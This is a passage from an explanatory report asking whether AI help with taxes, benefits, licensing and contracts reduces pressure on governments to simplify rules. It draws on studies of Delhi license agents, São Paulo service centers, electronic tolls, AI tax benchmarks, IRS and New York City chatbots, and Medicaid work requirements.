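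The researchers later sent six actors with different stories to 224 agents to find out what the agents could arrange. When an actor said he couldn't drive and had no time to learn, every agent offered to get him a license. They quoted an average price of 1,341 rupees, hardly more than the 1,278 they quoted to actors with no such problem.

Agents had much more trouble getting around the paperwork rules. Only half could help someone without proof of address, and those who could charged about twice as much. Only 8% could get a license in less than the legal minimum of 30 days. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials could bend a rule when their superiors couldn't easily check whether it had been followed. A supervisor can find a missing document or a wrong date in a file, but can't tell from it whether the applicant knows how to park.

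The experiment supports the part of Fredriksson's model in which officials make the ordinary route worse and people pay to avoid it. It doesn't test whether the agents caused the problem, because the researchers had no similar city without agents to compare with Delhi. Delhi officials might have failed people just as arbitrarily if they had taken the bribes themselves.

### An easier official route in São Paulo

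In 1997 the Brazilian state of São Paulo opened the first Poupatempo ("save time") center, which brought several government agencies together in one building. This let people avoid both the old offices and the paid helpers. They could renew a driver's license, get an identity card or pay a bill there, but the rules for getting each document stayed the same.

Fredriksson (2019), in *One Stop Shops for Public Services*, studied what happened when the state opened centers in 16 more cities between 2008 and 2011. Interviewers asked 720 drivers, in those cities and in 15 cities without a center, how they had last renewed their license. Fredriksson then compared how renewals changed in the two groups of cities over the same years. This helps separate the effect of the centers from statewide changes, such as the spread of the internet.

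The centers cut the average time for a renewal by about 104 minutes, from just under five hours, and the number of trips from five to about three. These averages include people who didn't use the new centers. For simple renewals, the four available routes compared like this:

| Route | Average time | Average trips | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport office | 296 minutes | 5.5 | 128 reais |
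| Driving school | 231 minutes | 4.7 | 188 reais |
| Despachante | 231 minutes | 4.7 | 256 reais |
| Poupatempo | 252 minutes | 2.2 | 106 reais |

The centers were almost as quick as a despachante and cost less than half as much. About 80% of drivers in cities with a center used it, and fewer people hired intermediaries, who weren't allowed to use the centers for clients. People also had less need of contacts in the office. Only 5% of those who renewed at a center knew someone who worked there, compared with 16% at the ordinary offices.

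In Fredriksson's model, a center like this should also discourage officials in the old offices from adding red tape, because they earn less from people who want to avoid it. The 2019 study offers only limited support for this. About four-fifths of the time people saved was travel time, which the state could reduce by putting the doctor, the bank and the license counter in the same building, whether or not officials in the old offices changed their behavior.

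The state built the centers and kept the old offices running alongside them. IGC's summary suggests that this may have softened opposition from officials and intermediaries who stood to lose money. Direct File also added to the existing ways of filing taxes, but that didn't protect it from the companies it competed with.

The medical exam drivers had to pass was the part of the procedure that was supposed to keep the roads safe, and it was no more thorough at the centers than elsewhere. It required eight checks, including vision, hearing and reflexes, but doctors carried out about four on average, and a third of drivers said the exam took five minutes or less. The doctors were paid for each exam, so they had a reason to hurry, and many drivers were happy to get it over with.

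São Paulo shows that making an errand easier doesn't have to encourage officials to make it harder. The state itself provided the easier route, and the old offices got no share of what people saved by using it.

### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

Officials can benefit from a helper without having a deal with it. If drivers pay a toll without noticing, the road authority may find it easier to raise the toll.

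Drivers used to stop at a booth and pay tolls in cash. With electronic collection, a device in the car registers the toll and the driver keeps going. In *E-ZTAX*, Finkelstein estimates that after roads in the United States adopted these systems, tolls eventually became 20% to 40% higher than they would have been if drivers had kept paying by hand.

Finkelstein attributes the increase to drivers noticing electronic tolls less. In May 2007, researchers surveyed 214 people at an antiques show in Brimfield, Massachusetts, to learn whether drivers knew what they were paying. Finkelstein's online appendix explains that they chose the show because many visitors would have just driven there on the Massachusetts Turnpike, a toll road. Drivers who paid electronically were much less aware of their tolls.

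Two changes in behavior support this explanation. After roads adopted electronic collection, toll increases had less effect on how much people drove. The timing of increases also became less closely tied to elections, as one would expect if politicians became less worried about angering drivers once the booths were gone.

Electronic collection also saves drivers time and may be cheaper to run, so a higher toll doesn't prove that drivers are worse off. An authority might spend the extra money on repairs that drivers want. Finkelstein considers other explanations for the increase and finds that they are unlikely to explain the results.

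NBER's summary of the study, *Hidden Taxes Are Easier to Raise*, connects it to income tax. Economists have estimated that for every dollar Americans pay in tax, they spend time worth an extra ten cents on doing their taxes. Like Norquist and his allies, many economists and policymakers have suspected that this chore makes it harder for governments to raise taxes.

The toll study is good evidence that officials respond when people stop noticing a cost, which is the middle step in the worry about AI. It is weaker evidence on whether rules become more complicated, because a $2.80 toll is no harder to understand than a $2.00 one, and drivers can look up the amount.

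### Taxes taken from the paycheck

Income tax withholding seems likely to have the same effect on a larger scale. Before 1943, Americans paid their federal income tax when they filed their annual returns. To help finance the war, the government began requiring employers to deduct the tax from each paycheck. The free-market economist Milton Friedman helped introduce the system while working at the Treasury but later regretted it, believing it had made possible a government that was much too large.

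The federal government introduced withholding everywhere at once, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. The states adopted it for their own income taxes at different times, from Oregon in 1948 to North Dakota in 1987. *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (Dušek, 2006) used those differences to compare how tax revenue changed in states that had adopted withholding and states that hadn't yet.

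Withholding immediately and permanently raised state income tax collections by about 24% at the same tax rates, mainly because workers found it harder to avoid a tax their employer had already sent to the state. The state also got some money earlier and had free use of any excess withheld until people received their refunds.

Total tax revenue rose by about 8% after states adopted withholding, and Dušek estimates that withholding caused at most half of that increase. Much of its effect was to make states rely more on income tax and less on other taxes.

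Dušek based that judgment partly on revenue from taxes other than income tax, which rose by 3.8%. If a state had adopted withholding simply because it was a better way to collect income tax, it could have cut its sales taxes, for example. Dušek takes the increase as a sign that many states adopted withholding because they already wanted to spend more.

Withholding accounted for only about 9% of the growth in state income taxes during the period. Dušek also found no evidence that it led states to raise their income tax rates. This counts against Friedman's account, provided the federal tax worked similarly.

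It also counts against a simple version of the salience argument. If workers had stopped noticing the tax, lawmakers should have found it easier to raise the rate, as the road authorities did with tolls. Dušek doubts that taking the money in small amounts can fool people for long about how much they pay. But the study was designed to measure the effect of more efficient tax collection. It didn't include a survey of what workers thought they paid, so it can't rule out some effect from reduced awareness.

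One possible reason for the difference is that workers still had to file a return each year, where they could see the total. A driver with an electronic tag might never add up a year's tolls. Tax rates also tend to get more attention in elections than the toll on a particular bridge.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Fredriksson's warning about red tape doesn't apply to most uses of AI, because the company that provides a chatbot pays nothing to the official who handles the application. AI could even make corruption less profitable. In the invented licensing example, suppose a free chatbot explained the procedure well enough to cut it from ten hours to six. Doing it without an agent would then cost $60, so nobody would pay an agent $70. The agent would have to charge less and would have less money to share with the official, which is closer to what happened in São Paulo.

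A chatbot could remove only some of the difficulties that lead people to hire agents. In Delhi, about 30% of the people who started alone and then hired an agent said they had been confused, and a chatbot might have helped them. In the lesson group, 42% of those who switched to an agent blamed a failed test. A chatbot could have done much less for them, since many could already drive. Officials who wanted to protect their income could also rely more on hurdles that AI can't clear, such as in-person visits and tests they grade themselves.

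The warning would matter more if governments started to profit from the help. Suppose a licensing office offered a slow free service and a fast AI service for $30, and kept part of the fee. The office would earn more if the free service stayed slow. Even if nobody paid a bribe and the office didn't make the free service worse on purpose, it would have little reason to spend money on improving it.

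The toll study is a better guide to the risk when nobody makes a deal, because the road authorities gained from drivers' inattention alone. But the 20% to 40% increase can't serve as an estimate of how much AI would make rules grow, because a road authority can raise a toll with one decision and keep the money. A legislature that adds a condition to a benefit may save money if fewer people qualify, but it gains nothing from making the form longer.

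The effect of AI also depends on whether it explains a rule to people or complies with it for them. A driver who asks a chatbot whether they can park learns that there is a one-hour limit, and may learn why, which makes the rule more noticeable. A car that used AI to read the signs, pay for the space and send a monthly bill would be much more like an electronic toll tag. Its owner might not notice if the city doubled the price or added three more exceptions to the rules. Similarly, people notice a tax or benefits form more when an assistant explains it than when the assistant quietly completes and submits it.

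If rules grow as more people use AI, the history of withholding is a reason not to blame AI too quickly. Income taxes grew enormously after withholding arrived, and Friedman's view that withholding caused the growth was plausible, but most of the growth in the states had other causes. Dušek could find that out only because the states adopted withholding at different times. A similar study of AI would be possible if some states introduced an assistant that completed benefit applications years before others did.

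## How well does AI help people deal with official rules?

The worry that AI takes the pressure off institutions assumes that the help works. If AI keeps getting official rules wrong, people will still struggle with them, and some will complain. In 2026 tests on tax returns, the same model got most returns wrong or all of them right, depending on how people set it up.

### Preparing a tax return

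In July 2025 the best models correctly calculated less than a third of the federal returns in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test by the tax software company Column Tax. The returns were fairly simple and the models received all the information they needed, but they used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged who qualified for tax breaks. Column Tax concluded that AI needed a conventional tax program to do the calculations. The company makes such programs, but later tests support its conclusion.

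*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of task. In results from October 2026, GPT-6 working alone got 38% of returns entirely right. When the researchers had it first write a tax program and correct it using sample returns, the program got every test return right.

| Model | Alone | With web search | Writes and corrects a program |
|---|---|---|---|
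| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

(The percentages imply that the researchers scored about 50 returns for the first two columns and 40 for the last, so small differences mean little.)

Models working alone do badly on tax returns because a return is a long chain of calculations. Some entries in the test came at the end of 30 steps. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would get all 30 right only 74% of the time. GPT-6 alone filled in 83% of the entries correctly, but most of its returns contained at least one error.

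To avoid this, the model follows the official instructions to write a short piece of code for each line of each form. A computer runs the code on sample returns with known correct figures. If a figure is wrong, the model rewrites the code and the computer runs it again. The finished program does the arithmetic the same way every time, and an expert can inspect the code behind any figure. One piece of code calculates the cap on deductions for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers in 2025, the cap is $40,000 and shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, until it reaches $10,000.

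A program with a perfect score could still make mistakes that affect unusual families, because the test returns covered only about 73% of the alternative paths through the calculations. Han and colleagues also compared 50 pieces of code by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions and found seven that gave different answers for some taxpayers. Six of the differences came from mistakes by Opus, and the seventh came from a mistake in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 limit instead of $200,000.

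Real taxpayers also leave things out. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, an undated test of models from autumn 2026, withheld some facts and made each model ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got all the key entries right in 64% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result in 81.8%, but that standard is looser because a wrong entry doesn't always change the tax. Opus made mistakes on the medical deduction at more than five times its average rate. That is the deduction with a floor, which Zelenak mentioned as a complicated provision that didn't spread.

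By late 2026, AI could prepare many tax returns well when connected to a tested program. Typing wages into a chatbot and copying out the answer was much riskier. Tax software has done reliable arithmetic for decades, but AI can also ask about a person's life and explain the result, so it could clear up some of the confusion that remained with the software.

### Asking the tax office instead

People who don't use AI may not get better answers. During the 2025 filing season, staff of the Treasury's inspector general made 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in help centers, each time to ask one of three common questions, such as whether a parent can claim a credit for a child's college costs. *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) reports that they did not get full help on 30 visits. Security guards turned them away nine times.

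On the other 61 visits, IRS employees gave wrong answers 28 times. Only 33 of the 91 visits, or 36%, ended with full help and a correct answer. Twenty of the wrong answers were to a single question about how someone can recover their share of a joint refund when the IRS takes it to pay a spouse's old debt. The inspectors didn't choose the offices at random, so the result isn't a national error rate. Still, the errors are a reason to compare AI with real officials, who sometimes get the law wrong.

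The inspectors didn't ask a chatbot their three questions. Other tests use much harder questions, the kind a company might pay a specialist to research. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which mainly covers corporate tax. It scored 77.64% when graders gave partial credit, but only 49.22% of its answers included everything the experts required.

The answers that fell short were often incomplete rather than false. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest AI answers and met every requirement only 20.7% of the time, apparently because it left things out. But even its answers were longer on average than the experts', so length didn't guarantee completeness. An ordinary reader can check whether a quoted rule exists, but can't easily notice an exception that the answer never mentions.

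### The IRS's own chatbot

Some people who owe back taxes use a much simpler chatbot on the IRS website. It chooses from prewritten answers and doesn't use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), auditors typed in 53 terms in March 2025, and the chatbot failed to recognize 44 of them or gave an inadequate reply. It didn't recognize "Debit Card," and it answered some terms with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could only choose from a menu.

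The IRS said chatbots had reduced phone calls, but it had never analyzed whether they worked. Its data on live chats with employees, which people reach through the chatbot, was too poor to answer the question. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the system allowed three. Records for 2023 and 2024 listed 54% of live chats as unresolved, but auditors couldn't determine the true figure because employees had closed some chats with several codes and others with none.

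After an automated chat, the IRS asked people whether the information had helped. It then thanked them and added, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

In Zelenak's account of tax software, complaints lost their force because people had less trouble, so Congress heard fewer of them. Here, people had plenty of trouble and said so, but nobody at the IRS was listening. The agency did get feedback on its chatbots from its own surveys. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the National Taxpayer Advocate told Congress that 80% of the taxpayers surveyed had found them unhelpful.

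The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and said it had repaired the broken links. The office working on the agency's AI plans closed in March 2025, and officials told the auditors that the strategy was on hold indefinitely while the Treasury Department wrote its own.

### When the official answer is too simple

An official answer can be clear and still mislead people. Law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call one version of this problem "simplexity", in which a government presents complicated law as simple without changing the law or pointing out what it has left out. In a 2021 review of their work for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's articles, Kristin Hickman explains that such guidance can present disputed law as settled, add the agency's own interpretation and omit exceptions.

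One of the inspectors' questions at the IRS walk-in centers shows how this could happen. The question was whether someone who bought a home and soon had to sell it to move for work owes tax on the profit. A short guide might give only the general rule, that a single person pays no tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years. This person would then conclude that they owe tax. But people who have to move for work can often use a reduced version of the exemption, which may cover the whole profit.

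In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), Blank and Osofsky tested the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS website that asks people a series of questions and then gives an answer. Some answers matched a sophisticated reading of the law, some were wrong in the taxpayer's favor, and some would have led people to miss benefits they were entitled to.

A mistake in the taxpayer's favor may be more dangerous than one against them. A taxpayer who misses a deduction loses that money, but one who relies on the IRS's assistant and claims a deduction they aren't entitled to may later have to pay the tax plus a penalty. Blank and Osofsky argue that taxpayers should be able to defend themselves against penalties by showing that they relied on the assistant. Taxpayers would still owe the tax, but the government would bear more of the cost of its own bad explanations.

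Their work also makes the inspectors' results at the walk-in centers harder to interpret. IRS employees there are supposed to use a similar question-and-answer tool, and the inspectors marked an employee's answer as correct if it matched the tool's. If the tool oversimplifies the law, an answer could be marked correct and still mislead the taxpayer.

Blank and Osofsky acknowledge that automated guidance is often quicker and more personal than a printed guide. Their tests predate ChatGPT, and a current model can discuss exceptions at length if someone asks. But if an agency bases a chatbot on its simplified publications, the chatbot may still repeat their omissions in a friendlier and more convincing form.

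### New York's business chatbot

In fall 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, New York City launched a chatbot meant to make the city's rules easier for business owners to check. Journalists who tested it the following year got answers that said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot also couldn't correctly state the minimum wage.

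The city left the chatbot online. Adams acknowledged the problems and promised to fix them, and the site added a warning to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice," as reported in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). Later, people had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. The city also improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer.

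The warning put the risk on the people the bot was meant to help. An owner who followed its advice on tips would have broken the law, and the city could point out that it had told them not to rely on it. An owner who heeded the warning had to look up the rule anyway, so the bot had saved them nothing. (The 2026 article doesn't name any business that got into trouble this way.)

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing the city around half a million dollars. Someone on his transition team had read the reporting and suggested getting rid of it to save money. By February 4, more than two years after launching the bot, the city had taken it down and put a notice on its page saying that its "beta test has ended."

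In July 2026 the city announced more than 50 reforms to cut red tape and support small businesses. In NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026), Deputy Mayor Julie Su says that conversations with restaurant owners, barbers and others shaped much of the plan. The chatbot's failure does not appear to have prompted the reforms, since Mamdani ordered action on fees and fines in mid-January, before the bot came down. Business owners still had plenty to complain about after two years with a bad chatbot, but this case can't show whether a good one would have stopped them from complaining.

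### Contracts and other small print

People also agree to private rules they haven't read, in phone contracts and privacy policies. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher proposed that consumers use language models to read these documents for them. They tried the idea with GPT-3, a model from 2020. What they call smart readers can put a term into plain language and help a person judge it.

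GPT-3 is far out of date, and current models are much better at plain wording, but deciding what to leave out is still difficult. If a model cuts a gym's 6,000-word contract to 150 words and omits a clause that renews the contract every year, the reader is worse off. They can ask about renewal, but only if they know to. The corporate tax test is about a different kind of document, but it suggests that strong models still omit things experts consider essential.

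The optimists have a stronger case with contracts than with taxes, because customers can often go elsewhere, while a taxpayer whose assistant finds an unfair rule still has to deal with the IRS. If thousands of people's assistants warned them about the same renewal clause in a gym contract, the gym could lose business and might drop the clause. AI would then make companies more careful about their terms, at least where customers had a real choice.

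### Helping people claim benefits

Food stamps (SNAP) have complicated rules about who qualifies, and many people depend on nonprofit caseworkers to explain them. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions and ran a randomized experiment with caseworkers. Working alone, the caseworkers answered 49% correctly. They scored 27 percentage points higher with suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time.

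That brought them to about 76%, a big improvement but still some 20 points below the chatbot's own score, so they must have ignored many of its correct suggestions. This may be a sensible habit in people who have seen computers make mistakes, but it means that a model's test score can overstate how much it helps, and that even a nearly perfect chatbot would leave some clients with wrong advice.

The technology company Nava built a chatbot that explains the rules to caseworkers in plain language and cites its sources. Nava reports that researchers evaluated it in a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers and a 14-week pilot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles pilot tended to use it less over time, and the evaluators concluded that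 lasting use depends on continued support from the organization.

The trial used hypothetical clients, so the 40% measures better advice, not how many more families got food stamps. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with the officials who decide benefit claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, they argue that researchers need to test legal AI in the setting where people will use it.

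Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a smaller project, a pilot that directly helped people whose food stamps hadn't arrived that month. When one user switched to Haitian Creole mid-chat, the model continued in Creole. Guarino had expected awkward conversations and saw few, but the pilot was small enough for staff to take over any case that needed a person.

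These projects reached people who already had a caseworker or had joined a pilot. Others depend on what their state provides, and researchers at Rutgers found that SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish. A general chatbot can provide some of the missing help, but people have to think of asking it, and they won't have a caseworker to catch its mistakes.

### Appealing an insurer's decision

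Many American health insurers require patients to get approval before a treatment or prescription. In 2024, private insurers that provide Medicare, the public program mainly for older people, refused 4.1 million requests for approval, according to figures from the health research group KFF cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI for Prior Authorization Appeals* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, but 80.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded.

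Roughly 3.6 million health insurance refusals went unchallenged, even though 80.7% of appeals succeed. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports that companies and nonprofits now offer AI tools that draft appeals. Some of the tools' makers say 75% to 80% of these appeals succeed, according to ValuePenguin's *How To Use AI To Take Control of Your Health Insurance*. That is no higher than 80.7%, so the companies' own figures don't show that AI writes better appeals than people do. The comparison is rough, because the tools deal with a different mix of insurers and treatments.

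AI could do more good by getting more people to appeal. In 2024, appeals overturned about 380,000 refusals. Suppose AI doubled the share of refusals that people appealed to 23%, and the success rate fell to 60% because some of the new cases were weaker. Appeals would then overturn about 566,000. (The 23% and 60% are invented.)

Whether patients get this help may depend on who will pay for it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, a company that drafts appeals. An early investor said that selling to individual patients wouldn't bring in enough business. Drug manufacturers are a more promising source of money, because they lose a sale when an insurer refuses to cover a branded drug. Their funding could help patients who need an expensive new medicine more than those who need physical therapy.

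Claimable is also considering class-action lawsuits when it sees a pattern of wrongful refusals. Such lawsuits would be a good answer to the fear that AI helps people only one at a time. A patient who wins an appeal gets their treatment and has little reason to keep fighting the insurer, but a company that handles thousands of appeals can see when the same rule keeps producing bad decisions. Insurers are also using AI to defend themselves, so patients who appeal without it may find the process harder than before.

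### Which complaints would fade first?

AI is reducing some difficulties faster than others. In the corporate tax test, models did best on calculations, where the top score was 87.97%. No model scored above 74% on forms and filings, or on disputes and deciding which rulings apply. If AI does reduce the pressure on officials to simplify rules, it will do so first for rules that are tedious to calculate or hard to read. People will keep complaining about rules whose meaning is in doubt, because AI can't yet reliably predict what an official will decide.

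Whether people complain also depends on what they believe, so a confident wrong answer can prevent a complaint as effectively as a right one. The inspectors who visited the IRS centers knew when they had received a bad answer, but an ordinary taxpayer would have left satisfied. A restaurant owner who believed New York's chatbot about tips would have had no reason to ask the city for clearer rules until a worker filed a claim.

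AI help could therefore weaken the pressure for simpler rules before it is good enough to protect people. In the meantime, its mistakes would leave people with penalties and lost benefits, and they might blame the chatbot or themselves instead of the rule. Some of those mistakes would lead to disputes that officials have to handle, which would give them a reason to write more clearly. Better AI would spare people the penalties but also prevent many of those disputes, so the worry that AI lets institutions keep their rules incomprehensible is strongest when the AI works well.

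## Are governments using AI to add rules or to remove them?

Officials, too, can use AI to write new rules faster or to search old ones for requirements that nobody needs. By late 2026 American governments were doing both. Federal officials had also defended a demanding new rule by arguing that technology would help people meet it.

### Laws become cheaper to write

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, an essay on Schneier on Security, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier argue that legislators already want more detail in laws than their staff can easily produce.

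Some of that demand comes from lobbyists, who offer legislators free drafts full of benefits and exceptions for their clients. Everyone with a cause also tries to get it into the next big bill, because Congress may not pass another for years. In June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had generally accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress now has more reason to spell out what it wants agencies to do.

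Distrust between the parties adds to this. When one party controls Congress and the other holds the White House, Congress wants to leave the president's agencies as few decisions as possible, so it writes the decisions into the law. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of federal laws passed between 1993 and 2014, which found that major laws were 65% more complex under divided government than similar laws under unified government. Divided government used to be unusual but has been the norm since about 1970. It returns in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

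The 65% figure measures only how exactly a law sets out which branches, agencies and officials share the power to carry it out. A law that says which of four agencies must approve a grant is more complex by this measure, but the person who gets the grant may never notice. Unified government also doesn't reliably produce simple laws. Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House when they passed the complicated tax law of 2025.

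Sanders and Schneier expect AI to meet the demand for detail because it can draw on some knowledge of every subject and process thousands of pages at once. They compare giving a legislator's office an AI tool to adding several people to its staff, at far lower cost. If they are right, laws could grow even if the public complained as much as ever, because adding a paragraph would take so little work.

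Some of their points suggest otherwise. Members of Congress often prefer vague laws because they can leave hard decisions to others, and AI doesn't change that. AI can also make a long law clearer by catching inconsistencies. In 2015, four badly chosen words nearly got the Affordable Care Act struck down, which put more than 7 million people's health coverage at risk. The legislatures with the fewest staff copy the most text from lobbyists and other states, so a part-time legislator with AI might need lobbyists less.

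### Who is drafting with AI?

In 2023 Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT, largely to make a point. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the practice has since become ordinary. The Trump administration reportedly plans to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transportation rules, and the Department of Education is experimenting with AI drafting. Companies sell tools that track bills, analyze laws and propose new text. Lists of their clients call for some caution, because the head of one company, Vulcan Technologies, publicly denied working with two of the customers McQue names.

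Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, gives the most detailed account of how a legislator uses these tools. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff. Priestley used AI to research how other states protect the personal data they hold. That research led her to a California law, then to a conversation with a digital rights group, and finally to a bill of her own. She also uses AI to summarize long bills in a few sentences for colleagues and constituents.

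Priestley's bill might not exist without AI, so it is a small piece of evidence that AI leads to more law. But it might be a good law, and constituents get a better explanation of it than they would have otherwise. The explanation doesn't shorten the bill, though, and legislators who can always attach a clear summary may feel less need to make the law itself clear.

McQue's experts are more worried about mistakes than about length. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that twenty-year-old interns already write a lot of legislation, which more senior people check. Priestley says legislative staff fear that lobbyists will use AI to produce polished amendments that get into a bill before any of the legislature's lawyers see them, though she knew of no case of this happening.

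Nobody has shown that legislators who use AI write longer or more complicated laws. This would be difficult to find out, because legislators don't have to disclose that they used AI. In 2023, a Brazilian city council passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

### What might happen to contracts

Companies face a similar choice about their contracts, which they can change much faster than Congress can change a law. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman considers what companies will do now that customers can use AI to argue with them. He begins with Svetlana, a New York tenant who had complained about two years of broken laundry machines and then received a rent increase. She asked ChatGPT for a letter, told it to "add more legalese," and got the machines fixed.

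Hoffman, a law professor, sees two ways companies might respond. One is to write more detailed contracts. If customers can easily challenge anything ambiguous, a company has a reason to define every term and close every gap, and it can use AI to test a draft against imaginary difficult customers before anyone signs it.

Or institutions might write vaguer rules, because clear exclusions are easier to dispute with a language model's help. If an insurance policy excludes "damage from water entering below ground level," a customer can have a model produce three reasons why their basement doesn't count. A policy that covers only "sudden and accidental" damage is harder to argue with, because the dispute is then about what happened in the basement, and the insurer may know more about that than the customer does.

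Hoffman guesses that companies will do both, keeping the contract's grounds for refusing a claim vague while making its claims procedure stricter, with shorter deadlines, more documents and more steps. An insurance lawyer he quotes expects more cases to end in "procedural dismissals instead of substantive decisions."

These are predictions, and Hoffman doesn't compare the number of contract terms before and after ChatGPT. One reader of the post reasonably objected that detail may not protect companies, because every extra clause gives an AI model another possible conflict to find. Courts may also refuse to enforce a harsh deadline, though Hoffman notes that a customer would usually need a lawyer to win that argument.

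If Hoffman is right, AI will move the difficulty of contracts from wording, which AI handles well, to deadlines and proof, rather than simply make them longer or shorter. AI can remind someone of a deadline, but it can't produce a receipt they threw away. A customer who reads a vague contract with AI's help still won't know whether the company will pay.

### Proving that you work

The 2025 US tax law added a rule that relies heavily on deadlines and proof to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Many adults on Medicaid must show that they spend at least 80 hours a month working, studying, training or volunteering, unless they qualify for an exemption. The rule could apply to about 18.5 million people in 42 states and Washington, D.C., according to *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026).

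Officials defended the added paperwork by pointing to technology. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, said in August 2025 that earlier efforts had fallen short but this one would succeed "because we have technologies now." He said people would be able to verify their income within seven minutes. Brian Blase, a think-tank president who helped design the changes, said today's AI should make it easy for people to report how they spend their time.

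KFF Health News' *Officials Show Little Proof That New Tech Will Help Medicaid Enrollees* looked for evidence behind these statements and found very little. Louisiana had tested one of the tools that summer by texting a link to just over 13,000 people, and 894 of them completed the check. The tool connected to payroll companies' websites and didn't use AI to judge what people had been doing. It could confirm wages, but not volunteering or most reasons for an exemption.

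Oz was already making this case when only the House had approved the bill. He announced that his agency was planning a system to gather all the relevant data in one place, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Developing IT System to Help States Implement Work Requirements*. Daniel Tsai, who ran Medicaid under President Biden, replied that such systems "do not work" and had cost a great deal. Congress heard both statements while it could still have changed the rule.

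### What the earlier trials found

Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and 18,000 people lost their coverage in seven months. Most of them were working or qualified for an exemption but couldn't get through the process of proving it, according to research summarized in Adusumilli's *The Technology Architecture for Work Requirement Implementation*. Adusumilli's companion piece, *From Philosophy to Implementation*, adds that employment did not measurably rise.

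Georgia instead used its work requirement to offer Medicaid to people who hadn't been able to get it before, provided they could show they were working or doing something similar. The program cost more than $86 million in its first 18 months and enrolled 6,500 people, or about $13,000 per person. Enrollment was 75% lower than the state had expected for the first year alone, according to the Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Tracking Medicaid Patients’ Work Status May Prove Difficult for States*.

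Georgia eventually spent nearly $100 million on its Medicaid work requirements, including $55 million on technology to verify what people were doing, according to Axios' *New Medicaid work rules put states in a bind* (2025). Doctors for America's *Implementing New Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that more than a fifth of applicants were turned down for administrative reasons. The group campaigns against the requirements, and some of those applicants may not have been eligible anyway.

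Neither state had anything like today's AI when it designed its system, so these results can't show that the new rule will go as badly. Arkansas also seems to have learned from the experience. Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025) describes the state's 2025 proposal to match people against existing data and coach those who fell short instead of dropping them permanently.

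Data matching should spare most people the paperwork. If a state can find someone's wages in its own records, that person doesn't have to send anything. State officials estimated that this would work for 60% to 80% of current enrollees (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026, *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*). If the estimate held for all 18.5 million people, between 3.7 million and 7.4 million would still have to submit proof themselves.

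Those are the people with the fewest records. Someone who volunteers at a food pantry twenty hours a week doesn't appear on a payroll, and a new applicant has no past Medicaid claims to show that they are ill. Six states told Tolbert and colleagues that they planned to use AI to process documents, match data or support their staff. That may speed up the handling of whatever people send in, but it won't help someone who has nothing to send.

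Some states have made the Medicaid work rule harder to satisfy than federal law requires. Indiana and New Hampshire will check people every three months, though the law requires checks only every six. Federal rules let states take people's word for some things in the first year, but at least six states are demanding documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Someone could be too frail to work but unable to afford a doctor to certify it.

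### Did the promise of technology make the rule possible?

This is the clearest case so far of officials answering a complaint about paperwork by saying that technology would handle it, but it doesn't prove that AI is already weakening the complexity constraint.

But officials wanted work requirements before today's AI chatbots existed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined five states that had planned them under the first Trump administration. Kentucky officials planned their version even though they expected to spend $270 million running it.

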